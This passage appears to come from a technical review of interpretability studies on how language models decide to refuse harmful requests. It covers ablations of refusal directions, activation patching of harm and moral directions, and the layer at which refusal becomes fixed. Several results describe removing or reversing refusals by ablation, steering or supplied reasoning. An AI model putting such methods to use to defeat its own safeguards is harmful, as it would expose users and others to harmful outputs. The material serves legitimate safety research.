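| Voxtral | 4.08 | 18 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | 20 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | 20 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | 20 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margin fell substantially in every model, but the share of refusals that changed ranged from a large majority to none. The original margins may partly explain this range. Subtracting the average change would leave Ultravox at 5.43 and DeSTA2.5 at 2.15, so both would still favour a refusal opening, while the other three models would end up slightly below zero. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from separate runs, and Foo and Lee caution that the data do not establish what the margins were for the answers they judged. The original margin also can't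 be the whole explanation, because only 24% of Audio Flamingo 3's refusals became harmful answers, even though its estimated margin ends up below zero. The researchers fitted that model's direction on the same prompts they used to measure its change in margin, so its change of −4.22 is not directly comparable with the others.

They warn that a first token leaning towards compliance doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, and that their ablations don't show where the model computes refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they compared the sign of the first-token margin with labels from models that had read the full answers. The two agreed in 97% of cases where the margin was above 3 or below −3. After ablation, when many margins were close to zero, agreement was only 70%. The margin was therefore least reliable for the answers that ablation had changed.

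## What the refusal decision reads and where it becomes fixed

Ablating a direction can show that refusal depends on it, but not what information about the request the model uses to decide. A model could refuse because of a single signal for danger, or it could draw on everything it represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a preprint by Reblitz-Richardson, tests these possibilities in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and compares it with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson, the sole author, registered an analysis plan in advance and published the later changes to it.

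The experiments use three directions and a group of directions, all based on differences between matched sets of texts:

- The refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.
- The judgement direction separates cases where the model is about to approve of an action from cases where it is about to disapprove.
- The harm direction separates harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones.
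- The moral subspace combines directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. In one example pair, a woman returns extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, or just counts her change before leaving the shop.

### A narrow channel before the answer

Reblitz-Richardson takes the refusal and judgement directions from the last template token before the answer, and calls this position the decision site. To estimate how many dimensions the activations there vary in, the preprint uses the participation ratio:

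$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal axis. Ten axes with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one axis has a variance of 91 and the other nine have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is only 1.2, because the first axis accounts for 91% of the total variance.

| Model | Decision site | Last token of the request's content |
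|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 (12.8 after rescaling each dimension) | not measured |

Activations in OLMo-3 have 4,096 dimensions, but at the decision site they effectively vary along only about 15. This is consistent with the position carrying little information besides what the model is about to do, though the low dimensionality doesn't show what that information is.

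The narrowness makes one common geometric test meaningless. A researcher might test whether refusal draws on moral content by measuring what fraction of the refusal direction's length lies in the moral subspace. A random direction in $n$ dimensions typically has a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its length in a subspace of $k$ dimensions. With $k = 3$, that is 0.03 if $n$ is 4,096 but 0.45 if $n$ is 14.7, so a measured fraction of 0.4 would be far above chance in the first case but not in the second.

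As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each moral direction lay in the span of the others, which should give a high value. At OLMo-3's decision site the values were 0.40 to 0.47, about what a random direction would give. Random directions that matched the spread of the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. If the test can't detect a moral direction, a low value for the refusal direction doesn't show that refusal lacks moral content.

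Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, therefore recommends against using this test wherever the positive control falls below the random range. The participation ratio alone cannot rule out a position. In GPT-OSS, the moral control scored 0.53 at the decision site, above the random limit of 0.48, although the site is just as narrow.

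The refusal and judgement directions from the same site had a cosine similarity of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen, all below the 95th percentile for random pairs, which was between 0.41 and 0.51. These values show that the directions are not closely aligned, but chance could easily produce them, since two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 almost 30% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo-3 and Llama as active separation between the two decisions, which is too strong a conclusion.

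An ablation also suggests that judgement and refusal are connected despite the low cosine. OLMo-3 normally refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction from the output of layer 16, the model refused 74, and no request changed from refusal to compliance. Removing any of five random directions changed no outcomes. The judgement direction may normally suppress refusal, or it may overlap with another signal that does.

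### Exchanging parts of matched requests

To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching between matched requests. One request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and its twin for help managing the employer's funds honestly. Patching the content of one request into the run on the other changes the refusal and judgement signals at the decision site. The next step is to patch only part of that content:

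$$x' = x_{\text{dest}} + P_k\,\big(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{dest}}\big)$$

$P_k$ keeps the part of the difference that lies along $k$ chosen directions and discards the rest. If the full patch changes a signal by $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ and the restricted patch changes it by $\Delta_k$, the transfer is

$$R(k) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_{\text{full}}}$$

A transfer of 1 means the chosen directions carry everything in the request that changes the signal, and 0 means they carry none of it.

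In the rank sweep, Reblitz-Richardson widened the patch from one direction to 16 and measured refusal on 42 pairs of requests. The directions come from differences between moral and neutral texts, starting with the direction along which those differences vary most.

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
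| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Adding moral directions beyond the third kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal, and random directions transferred almost nothing. Because OLMo-3's judgement signal responds to the patches, they must carry moral information that the model can use.

Choosing features by their variance can be misleading. The direction in the first row accounts for the most variation between moral and neutral texts and is also the most similar to the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.35, but patching it alone hardly affected either signal.

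All 16 directions together transferred 24% of the effect on refusal, so about three-quarters of what drives the refusal signal lies outside the moral subspace. The harm direction alone transferred 33%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on harm and that the model's broader moral knowledge contributes little.

The data don't fully support the first half of this conclusion. If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, about two-thirds must come from something else. In the original 23 pairs, the full patch changed the refusal signal by −0.0833. The harm direction contributed −0.0261, and the moral subspace with the harm direction removed contributed −0.0133. If these two effects are additive, they account for only 47% of the total.

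The rest of refusal's input could still concern harm. Lindsey and colleagues found separate features for particular dangers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one average harm direction would miss much of what distinguishes fraud from poisoning. The rest could also come from wording or topic, because the two requests in a pair differ in more than their harmfulness. The sweep shows which measured signals matter for refusal, but it leaves most of refusal's input unidentified.

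### How firm the difference between the curves is

The refusal curve was flat in two batches of pairs. With 16 directions, transfer was 0.27 in the first 23 pairs and 0.20 in 19 new ones. The new batch was too small to be conclusive on its own. It also provides a second test of only the refusal curve, because all the analyses use judgement values from the same set of examples.

Reblitz-Richardson did not calculate an interval for the gap between the curves at each step. The closest available test compares how much the moral subspace transfers to judgement and to refusal. The difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. According to the preprint's own calculation, resolving it would take about 140 pairs. A simple formula does fit the curve well. It sets the refusal transfer equal to the judgement transfer up to a ceiling:

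$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\big(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgement}}(k)\big)$$

The typical error is only 0.023, but a formula with an adjustable ceiling would probably fit any four points that rise once and then level off.

The sweep also measures movement along the refusal direction, not how often the model refuses. If the direction partly represents harm, as Arditi and colleagues' direction might, the sweep would show that "refusal" depends on harm even if the actual decision also used other information.

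Chat training seems to build most of the refusal direction, which suggests that the direction is more than a harm signal the base model already had. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same contrast in OLMo-3's base model. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the random limit of 0.070. The moral subspace changed much less during fine-tuning, with a similarity of 0.757 between the versions before and after. Part of the change in the refusal direction may come from the token position where it is measured, because a base model has not learned what the template tokens mean.

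Removing the direction from the output of layer 16 unexpectedly raised OLMo-3's refusal rate from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. All the changed answers were coherent. The removal gives every request the same value along the direction, so the model's decisions may have depended on other signals. A different form of ablation stopped OLMo-3 from refusing altogether, so the effect depends heavily on the ablation method.

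### The other three models

Reblitz-Richardson ran the same kind of exchange on Llama, but at layer 12 because of when the outcome becomes fixed in Llama. The preprint also reports a repeat of OLMo-3's test at that layer.

| Model and layer | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

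The title's claim that refusal uses only a slice of the model's knowledge does not hold in Llama, where the moral directions that affect judgement affect refusal just as much and the harm direction alone transfers 0.59. The gap in OLMo-3 also shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10 at layer 12, so the size of the slice depends on the layer measured.

The extra information Llama uses may not be moral. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether it was just several kinds of harm by building a four-dimensional harm subspace, which captured 21% of the moral content that drove refusal. A subspace of the same size built from positive and negative sentiment captured 24%. The first result suggests that harm isn't the whole explanation, and the second means that general negativity could account for as much of the overlap as harm does.

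Llama's refusal direction seems to carry some of this broader content. Ablating it lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left accuracy at about 74.7%. At half strength, the ablation lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, but the refusal rate was still 90%. If the direction encoded only the refusal decision, ablating it should change refusals before it affects moral judgement. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, ablating the refusal direction had no clear effect on moral judgement.

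Qwen falls between the other two. Its refusal transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone, so refusal depends on more than that direction. The gap between refusal and judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, and the preprint classifies the result as indeterminate.

The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the request, the similarity with harm is 0.98, but there the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts, so they would be similar almost by construction.

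### Many parts write one signal

Many parts of a model can contribute to a single refusal direction, $\hat{r}$. A component's contribution is the dot product of $\hat{r}$ with what it adds to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson calculated this for OLMo-3's attention heads and compared each head with a matched control. The top head, in layer 16, accounted for 11.7% of the effect specific to refusal. The top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. One of the top ten worked against refusal. The MLP layers supplied 38% of the signal written at the decision site.

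None of the ten leading heads mainly copied harm or moral content from the request. The conversion from harm to refusal is therefore also spread out, with no single component that obviously performs it. Many other heads can write the same signal, which may be why Arditi's early search found heads that were sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

These shares depend on a correction specific to OLMo-3. The contributions should add up to the signal present at layer 16, but at first they added up to 3.05 times as much. OLMo-3 rescales the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, and the first calculation left out this step. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLP share from 23% to 38%. Reblitz-Richardson explains that the original check would have missed the error because it only flagged totals that were too low.

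In GPT-OSS, refusal seems too spread out for any single direction to control it. Reblitz-Richardson tested directions from three positions on held-out requests. The best direction that left the output coherent, taken from the end of the prompt, changed only 4% of refusals. A direction averaged over the model's reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar result in the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where the refusal vector separated the data best of three candidates, but steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly.

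Kwon found a similar result, with SmolLM2 as the exception, in a July 2026 search that held harm fixed across 70 prompts. Many dimensions together predicted the outcome with an AUC of about 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but no single direction steered it.

A spread-out signal could still meet the working definition of a refusal decision, because the state that determines the outcome can occupy many dimensions or depend on many heads. But a researcher who looks for it one head, feature or direction at a time may find only small effects.

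### The layer where the outcome stops responding

In the toy model, removing the harm feature at layer 18 had no effect because layer 15 had already used it. Reblitz-Richardson's preprint looks for the corresponding point in real models and calls it commitment. At different layers, the experiment replaces the harmful content of a request with content from a matched harmless request and measures how far the refusal signal falls.

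In Llama, removing harmful content lowered the signal by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14. At layer 16 the change was 0.014, which was indistinguishable from zero. Llama's decision to refuse therefore seems to become fixed somewhere between layers 14 and 16, so a measurement at layer 16 would come after the decision. In OLMo-3, removing harmful content at layer 16 still lowered the signal by 0.62.

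A missing effect could also mean that the model was so certain to refuse that no modest change would register. An earlier attempt with Llama had this problem, because the model refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. The changes in the refusal signal had no consistent sign, but the same patches moved the judgement signal consistently, so the patching itself worked. Reblitz-Richardson then used 36 pairs from a range in which Llama refused about half of the requests, and removing harmful content at layer 16 still had no clear effect.

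Even then, the outcome was fixed in only one direction. Adding harmful content at layer 16 raised the refusal signal by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212). This resembles an OR gate, because removing the harmful content leaves an existing refusal signal in place, but adding harmful content may still trigger a signal if there isn't one yet. "Commitment" in Llama therefore means that an existing refusal no longer depends on the harmful content, although later layers can still respond to such content.

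The difference between adding and removing content first looked like a distinctive property of Llama. If $E$ is the size of the effect of adding harmful content and $D$ the size of the effect of removing it, the preprint measures asymmetry as

$$A = \frac{E - D}{E + D}$$

Llama's effects at layer 16 give $(0.142 - 0.014)/(0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82$, which means that adding had much more effect than removing.

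| Layer | Asymmetry in Llama | Asymmetry in OLMo-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

The difference between the models shrank by three-quarters at layer 12, before Llama's decision becomes fixed. Llama's asymmetry also reversed sign, so that removing harmful content had the larger effect in both models, though Llama's interval (−0.47 to 0.03) includes zero. Most of the apparent difference came from measuring one model after its decision was fixed and the other before.

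Layer 12 was one of several possible choices, and the effects there are not very stable. Removing harmful content from Llama at that layer lowered the refusal signal by 0.11 in the layer sweep but by 0.57 in the later run. Reblitz-Richardson points out that both effects are clearly negative, which supports the conclusion that Llama's refusal decision is not yet fixed by layer 12 but does not support a precise estimate of the asymmetry.

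Another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B offers a possible parallel. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes replacing the part of an activation associated with harmful prompts with its average on benign ones. When this was done at layer 17, where the two kinds of prompt were most clearly separated, the model complied with only 16% of 32 harmful requests. If the decision to refuse was already fixed by layer 16, harm would be easy to detect at layer 17 but no longer needed for refusal. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the replacement may have missed other harm signals. It does show that changing a feature need not have its largest effect at the layer where the feature is clearest.

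A model can also commit to refusing before it writes the refusal. In Sarvam-30B, steering with the harm direction lost much of its effect in the middle layers, well before the last layers produced the refusal words.

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse may not be fixed at any layer by the end of the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that holding the written reasoning constant made the outcome much less variable, and that small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether some models refused. Reblitz-Richardson also changed GPT-OSS's decisions after it had read the request, by supplying the reasoning. With reasoning that favoured refusal, the model refused all seven harmless requests in the test, and reasoning that favoured an answer reversed six of ten refusals.

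At GPT-OSS's decision site, the activation along the refusal direction shifted with the second kind of reasoning. About one in five random directions showed as large a shift, so this is weak evidence that the refusal direction carried the reasoning's influence. The supplied reasoning changed the activations at that position in many ways at once, so only the change in the model's answers is good evidence that the outcome was still open.
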